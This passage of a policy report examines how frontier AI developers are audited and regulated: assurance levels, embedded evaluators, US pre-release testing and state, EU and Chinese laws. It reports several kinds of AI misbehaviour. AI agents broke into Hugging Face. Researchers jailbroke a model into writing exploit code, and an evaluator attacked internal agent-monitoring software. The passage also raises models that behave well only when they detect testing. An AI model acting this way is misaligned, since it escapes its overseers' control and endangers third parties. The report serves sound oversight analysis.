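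### What can an outside auditor conclude?

An outside auditor's access limits how reliable the audit report can be. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence to place in it. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own claims.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What an outsider can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
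|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's statements | How well the company manages its risks more broadly, though it could still be hiding something important | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
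| AAL-3 | Still fewer unchecked assumptions, across more of the company | The same with greater confidence, but still without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose deception | The company isn't deceiving the auditor about anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

A regulator would need AAL-4 to prove that a developer wasn't seriously deceiving it, and nobody can yet provide that level. Even a gate at step 5, with independent tests and the power to refuse approval, would probably give the regulator no more confidence than AAL-2 for now, though that is still much better than unverified records.

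Several people behind the proposal work for organizations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably get more work if there were more auditing. This is a reason to treat their recommendations about how much auditing to do with caution. Their admission that the top two levels aren't yet feasible is more credible because it doesn't help them sell audits.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an unreleased model can still cause harm and a company with a well-tested model can still have poor control over who uses it. Besides studying the model, auditors would see how the company allocates its computing power, read records of its safety decisions and interview staff. They would also choose their own measures of safety instead of only confirming results on tests the company picked. Developers now usually grant inside access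 through private contracts, and can heavily influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what becomes public.

Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions change. They recommend periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, new reviews after a release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the rest. A one-time approval at deployment is poorly suited to findings that expire, unless the approval lapses on similar terms.

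### What access have embedded evaluators had?

Most outside evaluators have tested models through the same kind of remote connection that customers use. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, and has access similar to an employee's to internal systems, staff and documents. Other industries have long used this arrangement. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

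Charnock and colleagues describe the first two embedded assessments at frontier AI developers and recommend terms for later ones. The first two were much more limited than the assessments the paper recommends.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One person from METR | A small team from METR and Redwood Research | Teams with all the necessary expertise, from several organizations if needed |
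| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days | Continuous |
| Subject | Part of the software that monitors internal agents | How agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face | At least the monitoring of agents, the limits on what agents can do, and the model's own behavior |
| Access | Some of the monitoring systems | No use of the model involved and no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data | The same as employees who do similar work |

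The METR evaluator at Anthropic attacked the monitoring software and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This is good evidence that inside access can reveal problems an outsider would miss, since customers never see that software. But it is only weak evidence about the parts of Anthropic's monitoring that the evaluator didn't examine.

At OpenAI, the evaluators were investigating a past incident and couldn't use the model, so they couldn't put it in the same situation again to see what it did. They also had far more material than they could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their account of the incident is more independent than OpenAI's own, but because of these limits it isn't a full check of what OpenAI recorded.

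Under the recommended terms, a developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any information an evaluator asked for. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not merely embarrassing findings, and the evaluators would tell readers if a deletion affected their conclusions. The reviews would put developers' trade secrets at some risk and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what evaluators can take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor.

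Embedded evaluators could help most with a problem that Salvador rates as severe, which is that a gate at deployment gives a regulator little view of how a developer uses models internally. An evaluator who works in the building every day may notice an unapproved model in use. Being there every day also makes it harder for the developer to look compliant only during inspections.

By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive had committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's chief executive had promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Both commitments are voluntary, as was Anthropic's pledge to pause, which the company has already dropped.

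Even the recommended terms don't give evaluators the power to hold back a model. Evaluators would take serious concerns to a senior employee or the company's board, and eventually to a government body if the company failed to act. A regulator could supply that power by making embedded evaluators a condition of approval and having them report to it directly. A developer that denied them access to a system would then risk not being allowed to release it.

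## How did developers respond to US government testing before release?

Since 2024, the US government has had agreements to test frontier models before release, but no statute lets it block a release. Even so, in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models because of a government order, and OpenAI held back another because officials asked it to. These episodes are the closest thing so far to a trial of an approval gate for frontier AI, though a poor one because nobody published the standard a model had to meet.

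### CAISI's agreements with developers

The main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month if all of them followed the 2024 agreements.

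Developers frequently give CAISI a version of a model with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to happen in classified settings. Few private testers could offer comparable testing, because they lack the government's classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.

The agreements let the government examine models that developers could have kept to themselves, but it is much less clear whether they changed any model. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no example, and it names no release that a developer delayed because of a test result.

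Developers also had commercial reasons to cooperate. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that giving the government early access can help a company win government contracts.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's June order was meant to turn this testing into a regular process. Officials argued for weeks over how restrictive and mandatory it should be. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

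The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The government's access comes before the release to those partners, so the public may wait more than 30 days.

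The classified threshold determines which models the government examines. The order sets no formal standard that a model has to meet. It covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control.

In July a White House official cited the order as evidence that releases need no federal permission, but the text only partly supports this. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, but another clause preserves the powers that other laws already give federal departments. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the president signed the order.

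### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

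Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

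The government clearly caused the withdrawal, but whether it had good grounds is harder to judge. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials presented their evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had the most to gain from this comparison, but Amazon and CAISI were both in a position to contradict it.

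The government let Mythos 5 return to selected US organizations on 26 June. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to an older model. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

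The company also made promises about future models. It would give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside official testers, warn officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and supply computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. The draft scores four things:

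- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could get hold of it.

Such a scale might have averted the export controls. According to a source in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the government might not have resorted to them if it and the industry had already agreed on how to judge jailbreaks.

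The order probably sped up the new classifier and led to at least some of the promises. But Anthropic already had a process for fixing jailbreaks, and Amazon's report might have led to the same patch while the model stayed on sale. Some of the promises continued nearly two years of work with government testers.

The new classifier also probably did little to make the public safer. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the classifier blocks something that attackers could already get from older models, and ordinary programmers get more refusals as a result. Anthropic targeted one technique because the only complaint it knew of was about that technique.

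Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can prevent them all. Fable 5 returned under terms that were easier to meet.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was off the market. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. An unnamed source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Quartz (2026) gives the number of partners as 20 and quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer.

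OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company limited the preview at the government's request, and says it doesn't think such a process should become the long-term default. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that CAISI carried out additional tests and that OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, which was close to the couple of weeks Altman had hoped for.

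The request therefore changed how OpenAI released the model, and the government tested it further before the public could use it. There is much less evidence that the request changed the safeguards. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (a measure of computing time on AI chips) for automated attacks meant to find universal jailbreaks. It reported this work when the preview began and doesn't attribute it to the government. Some of the work may have been preparation for official scrutiny, but outsiders can't tell.

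Officials disagreed about whether the government had approved the models. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, according to Axios' source. He also wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. But when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6's general release, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

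OpenAI had good reason to comply with a request it could legally refuse. In the earlier invented example, a model is worth $500 million to its developer and loses $20 million in value for each week of delay, so waiting two weeks costs $40 million. If refusing could lead to an order that permanently kept the model off the market, waiting is better when the chance of that order exceeds 8%. If the order would last only 19 days, the chance would have to exceed about 74%. When OpenAI agreed to wait, Fable 5 was still unavailable, and OpenAI couldn't know how long it would stay that way.

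### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August, and White House staff went through it with companies three days later. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those attending. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), but the White House kept the text private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unreleased in September.

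Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios, for an August report also titled *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. Several officials share the review, and no single office is in charge. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, they also restrict internal use, which a gate at deployment usually doesn't do.

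Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. The government is then more likely to test the version customers will get, but developers have less time to fix the problems testers find.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap because users can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall the model. A developer could avoid a review by publishing a model's weights, though it would be giving away a very expensive asset.

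Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy around the framework "baffling". The order classified the cyber tests and the threshold, but not the framework itself. An official replies in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the government needn't broadcast something just because it is unclassified. Keeping test questions secret can make a review more reliable, but developers can't prepare for the review if its requirements are secret. Smaller companies can't tell whether the framework applies to them unless they ask.

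### Is it a gate?

The arrangement doesn't fit neatly on the five-step scale of gate intensity. It produces step 5 evidence, since government testers run their own tests on models without safeguards, but its legal force is below step 1 because developers don't have to notify anyone before a release. Officials came closer to imposing a real gate in June, when they removed one company's models and decided which customers could use another's. But they relied on a power that Congress hadn't written for this purpose, and on a company's fear that they might use it again.

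*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls this a "licensing system in disguise". Londoño opposes FDA-style approval for AI but thinks the current arrangement is worse in some respects. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds, within powers Congress has defined, and companies can challenge its decisions. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private over a complaint from another company and had no warning that the government might use export controls.

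Anthropic had worked with government testers for weeks before the launch, so the case doesn't support Londoño's conclusion that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. It instead shows developers that cooperating with one part of the government doesn't protect them from another, which is more discouraging. As in Henry and Ottaviani's theory, a developer that expects to lose its reward after testing has less reason to test.

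In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) makes many of the same complaints and concludes that vetting should be mandatory. He notes that the officials who heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak hadn't taken part in the earlier evaluations. He also suspects a political motive, because Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable as Fable 5, stayed on sale. The delay of GPT-5.6 weakens that suspicion a little, because officials restricted a rival's model within two weeks, although they made this a request and had given Anthropic an order.

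Londoño and Sexton both want Congress to write the rules. Published criteria would help developers whether Londoño or Sexton is right about how strict the rules should be. RUSI adds that without a common standard, each company has to bargain alone with the government, which puts a company already in dispute with Washington in a weak position.

### How much can CAISI test?

On the same day as the president's order, OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) observes that the strength of such a requirement depends on CAISI's capacity, so it would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests extending the deadline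 for a limited time instead of letting the release go ahead automatically.

The earlier worked example shows how much CAISI's testing capacity matters when a bad result can't stop a release. Suppose CAISI runs the full tests whenever it has time and publishes any danger it finds. The developer then pays $30 million for the fix and also loses customers. A developer could avoid the publicity by running the same tests first and fixing the problem quietly. Whether this saves money depends on how much the publicity would cost and how often CAISI finishes in time.

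| Share of evaluations CAISI finishes in time | Loss from bad publicity needed to make the developer run full tests |
|---|---|
| All | 222 |
| Half | 374 |
| One in five | 831 |

The last figure is more than the deployment's total value of 500. CAISI's tests would still protect the public when they found a danger and the developer fixed it. But the developer would be leaving the work to the government, and the public would have no protection when CAISI ran out of time.

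CAISI's budget is $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million to carry out its tasks under the president's AI Action Plan, according to Axios. Sexton wants at least $100 million, the amount in the original draft of the Great American AI Act, a House proposal from June. A leading developer spends much more than that on a single model.

Khan thinks the main constraint is hiring experts. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, but the people who can design good tests can earn much more at the companies they would be testing. More funding also can't immediately produce test methods that don't exist yet. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI systems are speeding up their own development. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop such methods with the developers,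 which could give those companies influence over what counts as dangerous.

CAISI may have become weaker since the summer. A September order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, so the centre is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that it has stopped publishing its assessments, has no permanent director and answers informally to a White House office. This account needs confirmation, because Head Topics is an aggregator and its budget figure of $10 million conflicts with the other reports. If the account is right, the government may still be testing models, but outsiders can't learn what it finds.

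### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It commits the companies to four layers of control:

- measures during training and deployment to track risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking into other systems;
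- an internal team that checks whether those measures work;
- outside auditors who check them too;
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audit reports and enforces repairs.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the accord's controls are. The accord is further from an approval gate than the June framework, because the auditors examine a company's controls and report to its board. No official has to see a model or a test result before release.

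Little evidence connects the accord to any change in what developers do. OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing, so the accord itself can't have been the reason. The signatories had already done some of what the accord asks for. OpenAI had a board committee overseeing safety decisions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had let outside evaluators into their offices.

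A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation may matter more, because the FTC enforces existing law. It is examining whether several leading AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, and Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives. A company that made false claims about its safety tests could then face a penalty even if no regulator had asked for the tests. But the claims would have to be public, and the FTC would have to show that they misled customers. A false report to CAISI might not meet either condition.

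In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. According to the Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise companies to have outside auditors assess their controls, to start or resume a training run only if senior leaders accept the risk, and to report incidents and near misses to the government.

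### Proposals to make testing mandatory

The main federal proposals of 2026 differ in who would examine a model and what the government could do with the answer.

| Proposal | Who would examine the model | Could the government stop a release? | What if there is no decision in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | CAISI | No | The developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Private verifiers licensed by the government | Yes, by emergency order | No one has to decide before release |
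| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Yes, with a judge's order | The release goes ahead |
| American AI Security Act (November) | NSA | Indirectly, through recommendations the developer must generally carry out | The developer may release |

All four would allow a model's release if the government did nothing. Anthropic had seemed to want a stronger government role in June, when it proposed what Khan describes as an FAA-style regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail their tests. It published that plan two days before the order against Fable 5. In responding to the order, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

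Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that nobody would have to ask beforehand whether the model should be released. He also warns that verifiers paid by the developers could become rubber stamps. Khan doubts that a country with only about five frontier developers needs private verifiers, because government testers could probably start sooner and stay more independent.

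Sexton would bar any model that failed a mandatory review, whether CAISI or private verifiers carried it out. He admits that giving the executive branch this power would make it easier for a future president to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. To limit the damage, he would put a time limit on every decision to block a model and make it as reversible as possible. He would also publish as much of each evaluation as security allows, so that a developer told to wait would know why.

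## How far do AI laws check what developers report?

While Congress considers these proposals, frontier developers already have reporting duties under state and foreign laws. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's starts in January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028. The European Union has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 and has been able to enforce them since August 2026. China has required a filing before public release since 2023, and it is the only one of the five that makes developers wait for an answer.

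| Law | What the developer files | When | Who checks it | Can officials stop a release? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Model report by the day of release, incidents within 15 days | Officials must review incident reports only | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, plus an ownership statement | Incidents within 72 hours | A new state office receives the reports | Not on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million |
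| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus an audit report | Yearly audit from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | Not on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act | Technical documents on request, and a model report under a voluntary code | Model report normally by release | The European Commission, which can test the model | Not in advance, but it can restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
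| China, filing rules | Self-assessment, test questions, information on training data | Before public release | Internet regulators, who also test the service | Yes | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |

### Frameworks that developers write themselves

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or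 a model that evades control.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can publish the summary on the day of release. The law doesn't require any official to check the framework or the summary, and it gives the state no access to the model. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as "very light-touch".

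Lawmakers followed the "trust but verify" advice of Bommasani and colleagues on disclosure rules, incident reports and whistleblower protections. But SB 53 neither requires independent checks of what developers disclose nor gives outside evaluators legal protection.

SB 53 avoids the worst flaw of the 1976 chemicals law, which let companies submit whatever tests they happened to have. It requires a developer to state in a framework how it will look for catastrophic risks, and then to do what it said. But the developer chooses the tests and the danger thresholds, and violations are harder to catch if it promises only "appropriate evaluations" instead of naming specific tests. The developer can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. Those terms would allow a change like Anthropic's decision in February to drop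 its pledge to pause.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This might cover the developer in the earlier example, which reported one pass and hid its failed run, because a true statement can still mislead. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers added an exception by amendment for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception seems fair, since tests of AI models are often wrong. But it also means that a developer could publish misleading results without breaking the law if its model recognized when it was being tested and behaved well only then.

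The incident reporting rules in California's SB 53 have a large gap. A developer whose model weights are stolen, even by a foreign state, has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. The other categories of incident also require actual harm, except when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so it isn't clear that SB 53 required a report of the break-in.

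Gates at deployment miss models used only inside the company. California addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, though a developer can choose another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't require officials to check whether they are true.

New York's law was stricter when it passed in June 2025, forbidding developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)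 notes that these could include additional publication requirements. The office could therefore ask for more detailed test records without a new law, though it isn't clear that it could require developers to run tests.

New York and Illinois both have rules that resemble an approval gate. In New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement covers the company's identity, contact details and owners, not the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. In the worked example, a week's delay costs the developer $20 million, enough to pay that penalty for about 55 years.

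### What would a false report cost?

The maximum fines in the state laws are small compared with the gains from lying in the worked example, where making up a record saves the developer $1.9 million over running basic tests and $12.7 million over running full ones. California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than either amount, so it wouldn't deter a purely profit-seeking developer even if the state caught every lie.

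| Penalty for a false record | Chance of exposure needed to make basic tests worthwhile | Chance of exposure needed to make full tests worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois) | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | 63% | No chance is high enough |
| $7 million (a later violation in all three states at once) | 27% | No chance is high enough |
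| $30 million (a later violation under New York's original law) | 6% | 42% |
| $600 million (EU maximum for a company with turnover of $20 billion) | 0.3% | 2.1% |

New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but its final amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California also cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million before SB 53 passed. Of these state penalties, only New York's original $30 million could have made full tests worthwhile in the example.

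The caps apply to each violation, and a court might count several false statements in one report separately. Even then, for a developer that expected a one-in-five chance of being caught, full tests would be cheaper only if it faced at least 64 violations at $1 million each.

Besides being fined, a company caught lying about safety could lose customers and staff, and shareholders might sue if it is publicly traded. These losses could easily exceed any fine in the state laws, and they are probably the main reason a well-known developer would report honestly. They matter much less to a private company whose customers don't care about catastrophic risk. SB 53 fines only large developers, so a smaller one could break the law's ban on false statements without facing its civil penalty.

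Since officials don't check the reports, exposing false ones will mostly depend on employees. SB 53 gives them fairly strong protection. A developer can't use contracts to stop its safety staff from reporting a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

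SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections, which could matter if a developer hires outsiders to run some of its tests.

In the earlier calculation, ten people who each had a 2% chance of speaking up gave an 18% chance of exposure. With that chance of exposure, a fine of about $10 million, almost exactly the maximum that both states first considered, would be enough to make basic tests worthwhile. Full tests would need a fine of about $69 million.

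### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. An earlier version of New York's bill included annual audits, but the final law doesn't.

Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and reports, not whether the model is safe enough to release. If a developer promised ten easy tests and ran all ten, the auditor could find it fully compliant. This text is from before the governor signed the bill, so the signed law may differ slightly.

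But those rules also include the ban on false statements, so an auditor who takes the job seriously has to ask whether the published results are true. Nobody in California or New York has to do that. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer published and any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The text doesn't specify whether this includes running tests on the model. The developer can make the auditor work on-site and restrict note-taking and copying.

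Brundage and colleagues explain that access to unpublished material is useful because public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or let readers tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. An auditor with the original logs could find out. The public will see a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The state is entitled to a redacted copy too, so officials may know less than the auditor about any problem the developer treats as a trade secret.

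The payment rules in the Illinois text fix only part of what went wrong in Gujarat. A developer and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor and can choose another one the next year, and the text doesn't require anyone to recheck the auditor's findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body that would audit the auditors against government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. They also recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. The Illinois text doesn't create such a body. It requires only that auditors have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, and few such standards exist for frontier AI.

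There may also be few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. The firm advises developers to start looking now. A developer that skips the audit faces the usual fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which may well be less than a thorough audit would cost.

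Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, also cover the people who check developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Developers would have had a reason to seek certification but could still have released uncertified models. They would presumably have preferred the least demanding certifier. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. That would help with the weakness in Illinois, although a register alone wouldn't show whether audits are accurate.

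### The European Union can test models after release

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks it finds. Finally, it must protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

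The act gives little detail on how to do this. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

Signatories promise to send the Commission's AI Office a model report, normally by the time they release the model. The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and give the evaluation results behind that judgment. Developers must also involve independent outside evaluators unless, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The first exception could lead to the same chain of comparisons that weakened American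 medical device approvals.

The Code covers incidents that American state laws leave out. Signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning about it, even if no one was hurt.

A developer can release a model before the AI Office has read its report, so the EU has no approval gate. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had much stronger powers than any American state. It can demand documents and other information from the developer. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

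The EU's maximum fine for breaking the main rules also applies to developers that give the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, or that refuse access for an evaluation. The maximum is 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. On the worked example's numbers, even a 2.1% chance of such a fine would make full tests cheaper than lying about them. A company with turnover of $500 million could face a fine of roughly €15 million, so the chance would have to be more than 70% for full tests to be cheaper.

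These are maximum fines, and the Commission must keep each fine proportionate to the violation. It also has to use its powers often enough that developers expect it to use them. The Commission could announce its checks in advance, as the Danish tax authorities did with their letters, by saying how many model reports it plans to examine each year. Without a commitment like this, a developer might reasonably assume that nobody will check its report unless something goes wrong.

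### China's gate tests mainly for content

China comes closest to a true approval gate. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, anyone offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and a filing. This is formally a filing, but in practice a service can't open to the public until regulators accept it. By the end of 2024, they had accepted filings for 302 services. Companies don't need to file for models they use only internally.

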